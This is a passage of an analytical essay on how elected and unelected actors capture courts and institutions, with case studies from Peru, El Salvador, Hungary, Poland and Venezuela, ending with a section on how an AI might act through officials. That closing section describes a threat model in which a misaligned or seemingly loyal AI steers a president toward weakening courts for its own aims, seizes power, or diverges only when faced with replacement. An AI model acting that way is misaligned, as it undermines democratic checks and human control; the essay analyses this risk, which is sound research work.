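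But voters had already supplied most of the majority, and he bought only the rest. He paid the deputies who changed parties an average of $20,000 a month, where the amount is known. At that price, a full majority of 61 deputies would have cost $1.2 million a month, slightly more than he had available from the SIN's own budget. The real cost would probably have been higher, because he would have run out of the most willing deputies and the rest could have bargained as hard as the television owners did. He and Fujimori were also obsessed with opinion polls and focus groups, according to *The Permanent Coup*, so they evidently thought they still needed voters' support despite the bribes.

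Much of what the intelligence chief offered belonged to the state. He could promise promotions and court rulings, and pay with public money, because an elected president had put him in charge of an intelligence service and left him there. An AI adviser would also be unelected, and it too would need someone in office to give it such things to offer.

In 2021 Montesinos tried again from a naval prison. Fujimori's daughter Keiko had just lost a presidential election by about 44,000 votes and was asking the election judges to throw out ballots. WOLA's *Former Peru dictator's spymaster reappears in alleged plot to swing recount* (2021) reports that he made 17 phone calls to a retired officer, Pedro Rejas, and appeared to suggest bribing three of the four judges, a majority, through an intermediary. But he had no budget and nothing to hold over Rejas, who revealed the recordings. Olivera made them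 public, as he had the Kouri tape, and the navy confirmed they were authentic, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Peru's 'Rasputin,' Vladimiro Montesinos, in spotlight for trying to influence vote* (2021). Keiko Fujimori said she had listened to them with indignation, and her opponent took office.

She is now president. Some of Montesinos's supporters had been promoting him as an adviser to her because he was due for release in 2026, according to *Ex asesor presidencial Vladimiro Montesinos permanecerá en prisión hasta septiembre de 2037* (Romero Calle, 2026). In November a court refused to merge his sentences for murder, so he will remain in prison until September 2037.

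## Whether legal capture needs popular support

Even Montesinos's bribery built on Fujimori's support among voters. On one common view, legal capture always needs popular support, because a popular leader can win the seats needed to pass laws and fill courts. Ambitious politicians would rather join such a leader than run against one, and judges who resist can expect few people to protest on their behalf.

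### El Salvador under Bukele

Nayib Bukele won the presidency of El Salvador in 2019 from outside its two dominant parties, and polls soon put his approval above 80 percent. At first his popularity got him little from the legislature, where he had few allies. In February 2020 he entered the chamber with armed soldiers to press deputies to approve a security loan, but too few had turned up to vote.

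A year later his party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats, exactly two thirds. On 1 May 2021, the day the new Assembly first met, 64 deputies voted to dismiss all five judges of the constitutional chamber, and they dismissed the attorney general too. The judges ruled that their removal was unconstitutional, but police escorted the replacements into the building that night. In September the new judges decided that a president could seek a second consecutive term, which lawyers had understood the constitution to forbid. Bukele won again in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote. On 31 July 2025 the Assembly voted 57 to 3 to end presidential term limits and lengthen the term from five years to six.

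Bukele's popularity owes a lot to the collapse of the gangs that used to control many neighbourhoods. The police and army have arrested more than 80,000 people under a state of emergency that began in March 2022, so some people may now be afraid to criticise him to a pollster. But he won his supermajority a year before the emergency, so fear of these arrests cannot explain that victory.

Nayib Bukele was already very popular when he walked into El Salvador's legislature with soldiers, but he lacked deputies of his own until an election turned that popularity into seats. His case therefore shows how useful popular support is for gaining offices, but it doesn't show whether the same deputies would have obeyed an unpopular president, because they have never served under one.

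### Weyland's forty governments

In *Why Democracy Survives Populism*, the political scientist Kurt Weyland counts forty populist governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020, of which only seven led to authoritarian rule. Most of the others ran into institutional checks or an opposition that mobilised in time.

In an earlier article, *Populism's Threat to Democracy*, Weyland argues that democracy falls only when two conditions coincide. Institutions must be weak in some way that gives the leader an opening, and the leader must have overwhelming support, which comes from either an extraordinary bonanza or an acute but solvable crisis. The crisis must be solvable because the leader gains support by ending it, and a crisis that nobody can solve discredits whoever is in office. Fujimori took office during hyperinflation and a guerrilla war and could claim to have ended both.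 Chávez governed during an oil boom.

If Weyland is right, popularity is close to a requirement, and weak institutions alone are not enough. But "overwhelming" has to be read loosely, since Chávez first won with a third of registered voters and Orbán twice kept his supermajority with under half the vote. Both had far more support than any single rival, which may be what matters. The comparison also covers only governments led by populists, who usually come to power by being popular. It can show which popular leaders succeed, but it provides little evidence about unpopular politicians who try the same thing.

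### How much voters punish

A leader's supporters could still put a stop to capture by voting for somebody else. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, measured how many would. They begin with a model in which a voter's payoff from candidate *j*, when there is only one policy issue, is

*u* = −α(*x* − *x*ⱼ)² − δ*M*ⱼ

Here *x* is the policy the voter likes best, *x*ⱼ is the candidate's policy, and α is how much the voter cares about the issue. *M*ⱼ is 1 if the candidate takes an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise, and δ is how much the voter minds that.

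Suppose policies run from 0 to 10, α is 1 and δ is 2. One candidate stands at 4 and the other at 6, so voters above 5 prefer the second. If the second candidate takes an undemocratic position, voters between 5 and 5.5 switch to the first. If the candidates instead stand at 2 and 8, the midpoint is still 5, but only voters between 5 and about 5.17 switch. Voters dislike the undemocratic position as much as before, but most of them would give up far more on policy by switching.

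To test this, Graham and Svolik surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,691 American voters in August and September 2018. Each respondent made sixteen choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature, with randomly assigned ages, professions, parties and policies. In seven choices, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor of the candidate's party should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. In four others, neither candidate had taken such a position. In a separate questionnaire a few weeks earlier, the vast majority of respondents had correctly rated these positions as undemocratic.

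An undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. But this average includes many unrealistic pairings, because the computer assigned parties and policies at random. In contests with the combinations that real elections usually offer, the loss was only 3.5 points. When the two candidates came from different parties, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate if both were democratic, and 54.8 percent did if their party's candidate took an undemocratic position, so about 13 percent of those supporters defected. Respondents were much harsher on the other party's candidates for the same conduct.

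Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, the 2017 special election for Montana's seat in the US House of Representatives. On the eve of the election, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast on election day in the same precincts. Voters punished the candidate by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts, and he won.

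A loss of 3.5 points is small, but it would decide a close race. A candidate heading for 52 percent would drop to 48.5 and lose, while one heading for 55 percent would still win with 51.5. This is a more exact version of the claim that popular leaders can get away with more, since they can lose a few points and still win. The estimate comes from one country and from candidates who each openly broke a single norm. The penalty might be larger for a government that breaks many norms and smaller for one that controls television.

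### Peru's Congress after 2021

Peru's recent history is the strongest evidence that capture doesn't need a popular leader. In 2021 Pedro Castillo, a rural schoolteacher, won the presidency with a fringe Marxist-Leninist party. Congress, then a single chamber of 130 deputies, was divided among many parties. *Autocratization without Spectacle* (Coronel, 2026) describes the coalition that came to dominate it, which included Keiko Fujimori's Fuerza Popular, the hard-right Renovación Popular, opportunists, and Castillo's former party, Perú Libre. In December 2022 Castillo tried to dissolve Congress in a self-coup, and the deputies removed him within hours. His vice-president, Dina Boluarte, took over and governed with the coalition, but Coronel writes that the executive now took orders from it.

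Peru's Congress was already unpopular when it started to fill other institutions. In an April 2022 poll reported by the news site Monitoreamos, 68 percent of Peruvians wanted early general elections. *Democratic Entropy and Transactional Rule* (Meléndez 2025) reports that approval of both Congress and the executive was in single digits by November 2025, and the website Latinoamérica 21 puts disapproval of Congress at 93 percent.

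On 10 May 2022, Peru's Congress chose six of the seven judges of the Constitutional Tribunal for five-year terms. The old judges' terms had expired almost three years earlier, so Congress had a duty to replace them. Each nominee needed 87 votes, two thirds of the deputies. The first got 98, with 21 against and 6 abstentions (Congreso de la República, 2022), and others got between 92 and 102 (Tribunal Constitucional, 2022). Human Rights Watch (2024) calls the selection process unfair.

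In February 2023, five of the new judges upheld a complaint by Congress against the judiciary and annulled a lower court's orders in an *amparo* case about a decision of Congress. The ruling, *Caso del control judicial sobre las decisiones de los órganos del Congreso* (2023), concerned how far judges could review what Congress did. That May, Congress appointed a new ombudsman, the official who is supposed to defend citizens' rights against the state.

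More importantly, under Peru's constitution the ombudsman also chairs the panel that selects the National Board of Justice, and the president of the Constitutional Tribunal sits on it. The Board appoints and removes judges, prosecutors and the heads of the electoral bodies, so Congress could influence most of the legal system through a few appointments, without packing each court.

Congress also acted against the Board directly, removing two members, Inés Tello and Aldo Vásquez, on 7 March 2024 over a disagreement about the age limit for the post. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025) notes that the two were then investigating alleged influence-peddling that involved members of Congress. Tello lost by one vote. One of the deputies who voted against her belonged to the commission that had brought the charges, whose members normally may not vote. Congress's press office replied that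 he could vote because he had missed the commission's own session. An attempt to remove the Board's president the same day failed. In July a court ordered Congress to reinstate both members. However, the law article *Tribunal Constitucional ariete del Congreso* ("Constitutional Tribunal, Congress's battering ram", 2025) argues that the constitutional judges helped to legitimise the campaign against the Board.

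### What held the coalition together

The conservative Fuerza Popular and the communist Perú Libre disagreed about almost everything parties usually fight over, but many of their deputies and leaders feared prosecutors, and laws that hinder investigations help suspects in both parties equally. In 2023 Congress shortened the time for which an investigation can suspend the statute of limitations, and its president, Alejandro Soto, then invoked the new law to ask a court to drop a case against him. Deputies also weakened the rules on plea bargains with informants, a main tool against organised crime. In 2025 they made it harder for prosecutors to seize suspects' assets, as Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) records.

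The arrangement did not depend on any one leader. Congress voted down several motions to remove Boluarte while she was useful, then removed her in October 2025 and replaced her with its own president, José Jerí. He lasted 130 days. Impunity Observer's *Organized Crime Booted Another Peruvian President* reports that the left-wing legislator José María Balcázar succeeded him on 19 February 2026. Four years earlier, Balcázar had chaired the committee that chose the constitutional judges, with Jorge Montoya, a retired admiral from the hard right, as his deputy. Voters who wanted to punish the government had no single person to vote out, and a rival could not break up the coalition by discrediting its president.

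The deputies' seats were also safe until 2026. Holding elections early required a constitutional amendment, which only they could pass, and they rejected several proposals while protesters were demanding early elections. A president can dissolve Congress in some circumstances, but Congress had narrowed them. A 2018 referendum had banned deputies from immediate re-election to make politicians more accountable. The ban probably made this Congress less accountable, because its members could not run again and an early election would only have ended their salaries sooner. Congress lifted the ban in 2024.

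Scholars disagree about whether all this amounts to capture. Meléndez thinks it doesn't. He asks how deputies who lack stable parties and constantly change sides could carry out a slow constitutional takeover together. In his account, wealthy people in illegal or unregulated businesses such as mining and logging want the state to leave them alone, and deputies who depend on their money vote accordingly, without anyone having to coordinate them. Barrenechea and Vergara, two political scientists who call the process "democratic hollowing", likewise see power in Peru as diluted rather than concentrated. Coronel answers that scattered votes may coincide now and then, but that somebody has to organise them to protect the same people year after year.

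The votes suggest that each side is partly right. Meléndez's account works well for laws that shield all deputies, because deputies can vote for such laws without coordinating. It works less well for the Constitutional Tribunal. Left and right had to agree on names beforehand to elect six particular judges in one sitting with more than 87 votes each, and the selection committee had approved its list unanimously. But the coalition was not a disciplined bloc, since it needed a disputed vote to remove Tello.

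### The elections of 2026

Deputies may have been able to govern without voters' support until their terms ended, but the real test was the general election of April 2026. By then they had changed many of the rules, and *Why Peruvians Distrust Their Democracy* (McClintock 2026) describes the main changes. In 2023 Congress abolished compulsory primaries, which would have eliminated every party that won less than 1.5 percent. In 2024 it brought back a Senate with unusually large powers over appointments, although voters had resoundingly rejected a second chamber in 2018. Congress had also banned Martín Vizcarra, a popular former president, from office for ten years because he had secretly been vaccinated against the coronavirus before the public could be. The threat of similar treatment helped keep at least one other popular former president out of the race.

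Thirty-five candidates ran for president. Keiko Fujimori came first with 17 percent, and Roberto Sánchez, a left-wing congressman allied with Castillo, came second with 12. Three relatively moderate candidates together won 29 percent, as much as the two finalists combined. McClintock thinks any of them would almost certainly have won a runoff, but their supporters had no way to tell which one to back. The top moderate won 11 percent, but he had been at 4 percent in the last polls.

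Fujimori won the runoff on 7 June by 49,641 votes, according to MercoPress' *Keiko Fujimori wins Peru's presidency as the full count confirms her* (2026). She led by just over 80,000 among Peruvians abroad, so she lost by roughly 30,000 inside the country. Luck also played a part. Polling materials arrived hours late in Lima, which by one estimate stopped 27,000 people there from voting. Sánchez had reached the runoff by fewer than 25,000 votes, ahead of a former mayor of Lima whom pollsters expected to beat Fujimori.

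Most of the old coalition did badly. To enter either chamber, a party needed 5 percent of the national vote and a minimum number of winning candidates, and only six parties managed it. *Partidos como cancha* (2026), an analysis by the Institute of Peruvian Studies (IEP), names Fuerza Popular and Renovación Popular among the six. Perú Libre failed to get in, as did three parties that had won seats in several recent Congresses and had local organisations across much of the country. Three of the six did not feature candidates from the outgoing Congress prominently in their appeal to voters. IEP suggests that voters who wanted to punish the incumbents were slow to find an alternative and then split among several.

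The same rules that wiped out its partners helped Fuerza Popular. With about 15 percent of the vote, it won 32 percent of the lower house and 37 percent of the Senate, but no majority in either. On 26 July its candidate, Miguel Torres, became president of the Senate with 30 of 60 votes. *Fujimorismo toma el Senado, gracias a una traición* (Alva, 2026) reports that the opposition lost because one senator deliberately spoiled a ballot. The opposition won the presidency of the lower house. Coronel adds that Fujimori lacks the votes to rewrite the constitution or take over the remaining oversight bodies.

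### A constituency of office-holders

Between 2021 and 2026, Peru's Congress captured institutions without the support of most voters, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that capture needs a popular leader. Its main supporters were its own deputies, who needed each other's votes for protection and appointments.

They also needed police and soldiers who would enforce their decisions. In November 2020, protests forced out Manuel Merino within a week of Congress making him president. After Castillo's removal in December 2022, the protests were larger in much of the country and the security forces killed about fifty people, but Boluarte stayed in office. Coronel attributes part of the difference to a split in the opposition, because Castillo had frightened many people who used to march together. The police and army also kept following orders, and they had reason to expect no punishment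 for it. Congress has since shielded them from prosecution for past and future abuses.

Voters still mattered, but only at scheduled elections. They had elected these deputies in 2021, mostly for reasons unrelated to what the deputies later did, and the seats lasted five years regardless of the polls. When the terms ended, parties without a following of their own lost everything. Fuerza Popular survived because it had a small, loyal following, which IEP links closely to the Fujimori name. The party had done much worse in 2006 and 2020, when no Fujimori was on the ballot. An alliance of office-holders can apparently do without popularity for one term, and it can use that term to make a small following count for more at the next election.

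It can also pursue only what its members want. Peru's deputies cooperated for years on immunity, appointments and favourable election rules because each of them benefited. Anyone who wanted them to use their power for another purpose would have had to offer something in return, as Montesinos did with cash.

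## What happened when the support was lost

The fourth premise of the argument about AI was that institutions stay captured even when the public turns against them. Hungary is a closer test of this than Peru, because Orbán lost an election on 12 April 2026 while people he had chosen still held the presidency, the top courts and the prosecution service.

### How Orbán lost

Péter Magyar, who beat Orbán, had belonged to Fidesz for twenty years. Scheppele told Gultasli in *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary* that few Hungarians had heard of him before February 2024. That month he broke with the party over a presidential pardon for a man who had covered up child abuse. He took over a dormant party called Tisza, which won about a third of the vote in the European Parliament election that June.

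Orbán's earlier challengers had come from a divided left. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) describes how Magyar took the patriotic centre-right position that Fidesz had held. He talked mainly about corruption, which he blamed for failing hospitals and schools. Graham and Svolik's model predicts that voters punish undemocratic conduct more when the candidates' policies are similar, and a conservative could switch from Orbán to Magyar without giving up much on policy.

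Ésik thinks that Fidesz kept most of its base and that people who seldom voted decided the result. But the party also seems to have lost many supporters. According to *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026), turnout rose from 69.6 percent in 2022 to 79 percent, while Fidesz's share of the vote fell from 54 percent to 38. Its support therefore fell from about 38 percent of registered voters to about 30, a loss of roughly a fifth.

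Magyar spent most of two years in the countryside, where Orbán's electoral map gave each vote more weight. Scheppele (2026) writes in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that Magyar sometimes held rallies in six or eight villages a day. Mayors loyal to Fidesz could threaten people's state benefits, and party bosses controlled public-works jobs, so villagers who disliked the government had kept quiet about it. At a rally they could see how many of their neighbours agreed with them. In McMillan and Zoido's account of protest, people learn this from the evening news, but Magyar didn't need a broadcaster's cooperation to hold a rally.

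Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats with about 53 percent of the vote. Sadurski calls the result a mirror image of 2022, because the rules that had given Orbán extra seats for winning now gave them to Magyar. If seats had matched votes, Tisza would have had about 105, enough to govern but 28 short of the number needed to change the constitution. Orbán's election law therefore gave Magyar the power to remove Orbán's appointees.

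Orbán conceded that evening. Scheppele (2026) reports in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* that many state employees, including some in the security services, soon wrote to Magyar's team to pledge their loyalty. People leaked scans of documents that Orbán's officials had ordered shredded. Within weeks Magyar had dismissed the head of TEK, an elite police force, who used to be Orbán's bodyguard.

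### The officials who stayed

Officials with long fixed terms had less reason to change sides. Magyar repeatedly called on the most important of them to resign, and at first they all refused.

| Office-holder | Term due to end | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tamás Sulyok, president of the republic | 2029 | A constitutional amendment removed him in July |
| Péter Polt, president of the Constitutional Court | 2037 | A new age limit removed him in September |
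| Gábor Bálint Nagy, chief prosecutor | After a nine-year term | He resigned in July and left in August |
| András Varga, president of the Kúria | 2030 | Judges gained a way to start his removal, but in August it still lacked detailed rules |
| The three members of the Fiscal Council | 2029, 2031 and 2034 | The council lost its veto over the budget in July |

Together, the president, the Constitutional Court and the Fiscal Council could have made it very hard to govern. The president could refuse to sign a bill and send it to the court, where Fidesz had chosen all fifteen judges and only five of their terms would end within four years. The Fiscal Council could do even more damage. Parliament had to pass a budget by 31 March each year with the council's consent, and if two of the council's three members withheld it, the president could dissolve parliament and call an election. Fidesz had also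 written almost fifty cardinal laws, which a government with an ordinary majority could not have changed.

None of this could stop a party with two thirds of parliament from changing the constitution. Scheppele, writing before the vote, expected Sulyok to ask the Constitutional Court to review any amendment that removed him, and thought the judges might strike it down. But in 2013 Fidesz, expecting to keep its two-thirds majority, had barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. When the amendment reached Sulyok in July, he said that it might conflict with constitutional principles but that he had no constitutional means to challenge it, according to XpatLoop's *Sulyok Signs Amendment that Ends His Mandate as Hungarian President* (2026). He signed it.

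### The 16th and 17th amendments

The 16th amendment to the constitution, passed in June, limits anyone to eight years in total as prime minister. Earlier terms count, so Orbán, who had served twenty years, cannot return to the post. Magyar can serve only one more term after this one.

The 17th amendment, which parliament passed on 13 July, was much broader. OSW, a Polish research institute, describes the changes in *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026). Besides ending Sulyok's term, the amendment restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen. It cut the judges' terms from twelve years to nine and let them elect their own president again. The court also regained the power to review budget and tax laws, which Fidesz had restricted in 2010. Public finances, state property and farmland sales became matters for ordinary legislation. The amendment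 also bars deputies who have served twelve years from standing for parliament again.

Parliament replaced Sulyok with András Baka. Orbán's government had cut short Baka's own term as president of the Supreme Court. Magyar had promised broad consultations about the choice, but he named the chess grandmaster Judit Polgár as his favourite before they had begun. OSW thinks this mistake contributed to his party's first fall in the polls.

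On 27 July parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a law professor, to the Constitutional Court. HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reports that it acted so quickly that critics compared the procedure to Orbán's methods. Parliament elected five more judges on 15 September (Vajdaság MA, *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait*, 2026). On 2 November the judges chose Sonnevend as their president for three years, according to Gábor's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új elnökét* (2026). Six new judges are not a majority of fifteen, so unless several seats were empty, some judges from Orbán's time must have voted for Sonnevend.

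The post of chief prosecutor took longer to fill. Baka nominated Zoltán Szathmáry, a senior prosecutor, on 21 September. The next day Magyar announced that Tisza would not support Szathmáry and asked for another name. The president's office replied that the decision was now parliament's, and a week later parliament rejected him. infoGyőr's *Megválasztotta Fejes Pétert legfőbb ügyésznek a parlament* (2026) cites a possible reason from press reports, that Szathmáry's sibling was a suspect in a criminal case. Baka then nominated Péter Fejes, a retired county prosecutor, and parliament elected him on 3 November by 139 votes to 6, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Parliament Elects Péter Fejes as Hungary’s Chief Public Prosecutor* (2026).

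### Whether the repair had to break the law

Scheppele defends the removals, and she told Gultasli that Magyar would have to "break the law to make the law". In her view, a country is democratic only if the next election can replace the government. Orbán's appointees could block any law that held Fidesz to account, and Fidesz had written laws that protected them. A case against the president would go to the Constitutional Court, and only that court's judges could remove one of their colleagues. A new government that followed all these rules would leave the old one in control.

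She still wants European law to limit what a new government may do. Hungary has bound itself to the EU treaties and to the European Convention on Human Rights. She thinks the government may set aside a national law that conflicts with those standards, as lawyers do when any two laws conflict. She has also proposed a new court above the Constitutional Court that would check Hungarian law against European law, so that nobody would need to dismiss the existing judges.

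Scheppele concedes that European law doesn't cover every subject. Someone also has to decide whether a national law must give way. If the government decides, a future majority could make the same claim for worse reasons.

Gergely Gulyás, who leads Fidesz's deputies, called the removal of a sitting president inconceivable in a constitutional democracy, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Bence Rétvári of KDNP, Fidesz's junior partner, complained that parliament had removed a head of state with one sentence, according to IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*. Fidesz had itself cut Baka's term short in 2011, which makes the objection awkward for it to raise, though the objection may still be right.

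The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that had criticised Orbán for years, agreed that the removals were necessary but objected to how the government carried them out. The government published its draft on 22 June and allowed five days for comments. The committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) argues that Hungarian law required at least eight days. The general part of the government's written reasons was a single sentence. The committee wanted the government to set out what each official had done wrong, partly to make it harder for a later government to use the case as a precedent.

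The committee relied on a March 2026 opinion on Poland by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The Commission reasoned that officials are protected from removal to preserve the rule of law, so the protection can be set aside if it prevents the rule of law from being restored. The government must then give clear public reasons, consult widely, avoid disproportionate harm to the people it removes and let an independent procedure choose their successors. This position is more flexible than Scheppele suggests when she says the Commission insists on lawful means at every step.

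The 17th amendment did not meet the conditions on reasons and consultation, and probably not the one on successors either, since one party's deputies could still elect the new judges alone. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026) argues that it also removed the wrong set of judges. The amendment's age limit caught four people because of their dates of birth. The paper argues instead for ending the term of every judge whom Fidesz had elected without the opposition, and giving today's opposition a say in the replacements.

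They also worry about the Kúria, where the government left the judges to decide whether to remove Varga. They expect removal to require two thirds of the judges who vote, in which case he could keep his post even if a majority voted against him.

Magyar may not have broken much law. Two thirds of parliament passed the amendment, the president signed it and no court had the power to review its content. The clearest breach was the short consultation. The amendment is about as formally valid as Orbán's constitutional changes were, which is a good reason to judge both by what they did.

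### What Magyar's critics fear

Ending the terms of sitting officials is a warning sign of capture, and Magyar did it several times in one summer. The limit on deputies' terms has fewer defenders. Tisza had not announced it before the draft appeared, and the Helsinki Committee saw no connection between the limit and restoring the rule of law. Earlier service counts toward the limit, so it keeps many Fidesz deputies out of the next election, but it will not affect most of Tisza's deputies for years because they are new.

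Center for American Progress' *Hungary After Orbán*, written after a July visit to Budapest, raises concerns about the police as well. Investigators had raided a Fidesz data centre in an embezzlement case, and police had detained a conservative influencer on a terrorism charge that was later dropped. The investigators may have had good grounds, but they explained little. Scheppele is concerned about the new office for recovering stolen public assets, because the draft law did not let courts review its decisions. The government also announced that it would stop placing state advertising with the media foundation that Orbán's allies set up. That foundation may not deserve the money, but Orbán had put pressure on critical papers in the same way.

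Conservatives abroad raised a different objection. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, McCarthy (2026) argues that voters did not give Magyar a mandate to weaken the institutions that had defended Hungary against Brussels.

Several of the changes make it easier to take power away from Tisza. Its successor will need fewer two-thirds votes to reverse its policies, the Constitutional Court can again strike down its budgets, and Magyar must leave office after eight years. But the new chief prosecutor's nine-year term will run past the elections due in 2030 and 2034. The government has promised to change the election law, which Scheppele counts among the three most urgent reforms. Under the current law, Tisza could win another two-thirds majority with about half the vote.

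### Poland without the votes

Donald Tusk's coalition narrowly defeated Law and Justice in Poland in 2023 and has had a much harder time than Magyar. It cannot change the constitution or override a presidential veto, which takes three fifths of deputies. The president was an ally of Law and Justice, and in 2025 voters narrowly elected another ally of the party. The Constitutional Tribunal, which Law and Justice had filled, could strike down any law the president did not veto.

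The new government has refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings, as Law and Justice did in 2016. Scheppele admits that this is neither elegant nor legal.

The ordinary courts were a bigger problem. By her count, Law and Justice had appointed 3,500 judges through a politicised procedure, and the state has no spare judges to replace them. Adam Bodnar, the justice minister, wanted to treat them according to how they had got their posts:

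- Judges who had trained for the profession and entered at the bottom would stay.
- Judges whom Law and Justice had promoted would go back to their previous courts.
- People brought in from outside, mostly to the highest courts, would lose their posts.

The Venice Commission objected to parts of the plan, and the president could have vetoed it anyway. Scheppele writes that by mid-2026 the coalition had made only modest gains in most of a four-year term, and that Law and Justice had led the polls for a time. Law and Justice had captured less than Orbán and broken more laws doing it. But its appointees lasted longer than his, because the government that followed it had fewer votes than the one that followed Orbán's.

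### Venezuela with soldiers

Venezuela's government lost the support of most voters a decade before its president lost power. Nicolás Maduro took over when Chávez died in 2013, and in December 2015 the opposition won two thirds of the National Assembly. The outgoing deputies then appointed thirteen new justices to the Supreme Tribunal. Within days the tribunal suspended several of the newly elected deputies, which deprived the opposition of its two-thirds majority. When the Assembly seated some of them anyway, the tribunal declared all its acts void.

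After the presidential election of 28 July 2024, the electoral council announced that Maduro had won with 51 percent, but it never published results for each polling station. Each of Venezuela's voting machines prints a tally sheet, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. The opposition gathered copies from more than 80 percent of the machines and put them online. In those tallies, its candidate, Edmundo González, had about two thirds of the vote. The Carter Center, which had sent observers, said the election could not be considered democratic. The Supreme Tribunal upheld Maduro's victory in August.

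Many people did not believe the result the electoral council announced, and protests began the next day. Maduro relied on police, soldiers and armed supporters to end them. About two dozen people died, and the authorities arrested some two thousand. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a third term in January 2025.

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas, seized Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. The Supreme Tribunal then told the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over as acting president. It avoided declaring the presidency permanently vacant, because the constitution would then have required an election within thirty days. In February the National Assembly, which Maduro's party had long since won back, passed an amnesty for political prisoners under heavy American pressure. The captured institutions that had protected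 Maduro remained in place after his removal, but they now served a government that had to satisfy the United States.

### How often countries recover

Scheppele cites two cross-national counts that seem to conflict. In one, Marina Nord and colleagues studied 102 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a country turned back from growing autocracy, and nearly 70 percent ended in democracy. Democracy had broken down completely in 39 of the 45 countries that had been democracies beforehand, and 33 of those 39 became democracies again.

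Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr built on those data and found that over the last thirty years, 90 percent of the democracies that had recovered began to slide again within five years. Both findings can be true, because a country can restore democracy and then start losing it again, and a new slide does not necessarily end in breakdown.

Neither count measures how likely a captured democracy is to recover. Both cover only countries that had already started to turn back toward democracy, so they leave out those where the ruler stayed in power, such as Venezuela after 2015. Including such cases would lower the average.

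### How long captured bodies last

The media friendly to Orbán changed sides fastest. After the April election, TV2, Hungary's most popular channel, dismissed its news director and stopped broadcasting news, and a businessman allied with Orbán offered to give the new government all his media holdings. The owners of these outlets had depended on state money, which Orbán no longer controlled.

Courts and other bodies with fixed terms lasted longer. How long depended mainly on how many seats the winner had in parliament. With two thirds of the seats, Magyar removed Hungary's president about three months after the election and the head of the Constitutional Court in less than five months. In Poland, judges chosen by Law and Justice were still obstructing the new government more than two years after it took office. They can continue until their terms end or somebody wins a large enough majority.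 Venezuela's tribunal has outlasted the government's popularity by more than ten years, but only because soldiers and police backed it.

The fourth premise therefore holds for appointed bodies when the election winner lacks the votes to change the rules. It is much weaker for the government itself. Maduro kept the presidency after losing an election because enforcers obeyed him. Orbán never asked Hungary's police to do the same, so nobody knows whether they would have.

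## What an AI could do through human officials

The third premise of the argument about AI was that an AI could get office-holders to perform formally valid acts or perform them itself. An AI that holds no office would have to work through people who do, as Montesinos did.

### Who is using whom

A president who wants more power might use an AI to weaken the courts, or a misaligned AI might steer a president towards weakening them to serve its own aims. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mostly about people who want power, but it also covers a mixture of the two. A leader might seize power with the help of AI systems that only seem loyal, and those systems might then take power for themselves. Davidson and his co-authors think leaders are less likely to rely on an AI that is obviously misaligned.

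An obedient AI and a misaligned one can look identical from outside. In both cases, the AI drafts a bill, the president backs it and the deputies pass it. If the president asked how to stay in office, an obedient AI would recommend friendly judges. A misaligned one might recommend the same judges, because nearly any aim is easier to reach through a president who faces fewer checks. The two would behave differently only when the president wanted something the misaligned AI did not, such as replacing it with a rival product. Reporters and judges who watch the president can't see that difference in advance. Forethought recommends that independent auditors examine the model and its training data for hidden objectives.

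### Drafting laws

Helpers did several kinds of work for the leaders in Hungary, Venezuela and Peru. The evidence on whether an AI could do that work varies in quality.

| Task | Who did it in the cases | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting laws | Orbán's government, which wrote a constitution in private | Tests of legal work, and governments' own use |
| Finding gaps between rules | Peru's Congress, which reinterpreted the limit on presidential terms | Tests on real and invented rules |
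| Planning the order of steps | Fidesz, which changed how judges were nominated before it added seats | Indirect |
| Judging candidates for loyalty | Orbán, who approved every Fidesz candidate | Indirect |
| Bargaining and monitoring deals | Montesinos | Simulated workplaces |

Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, tests models by giving them a folder of documents and asking for a finished piece of legal work. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion that experts set. In May 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1 percent of the tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on 19 November, with 27 percent. The test had changed since May, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

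Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 percent of the individual criteria but passed only 27 percent of the tasks, because passing a task requires meeting all of its criteria. If a task has 35 criteria and a model has a 96.3 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 35 about 27 percent of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is stricter and gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication. OpenAI's Astra for Law leads that benchmark, passing 20.8 percent of the tasks and meeting 94.4 percent of the criteria.

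Work like this would be unsafe to sign without reading, but a few competent lawyers could correct it, and a government would need fewer lawyers than before. The tasks come from fields such as mergers, patents and property, so they are weaker evidence of how well an AI would do constitutional law.

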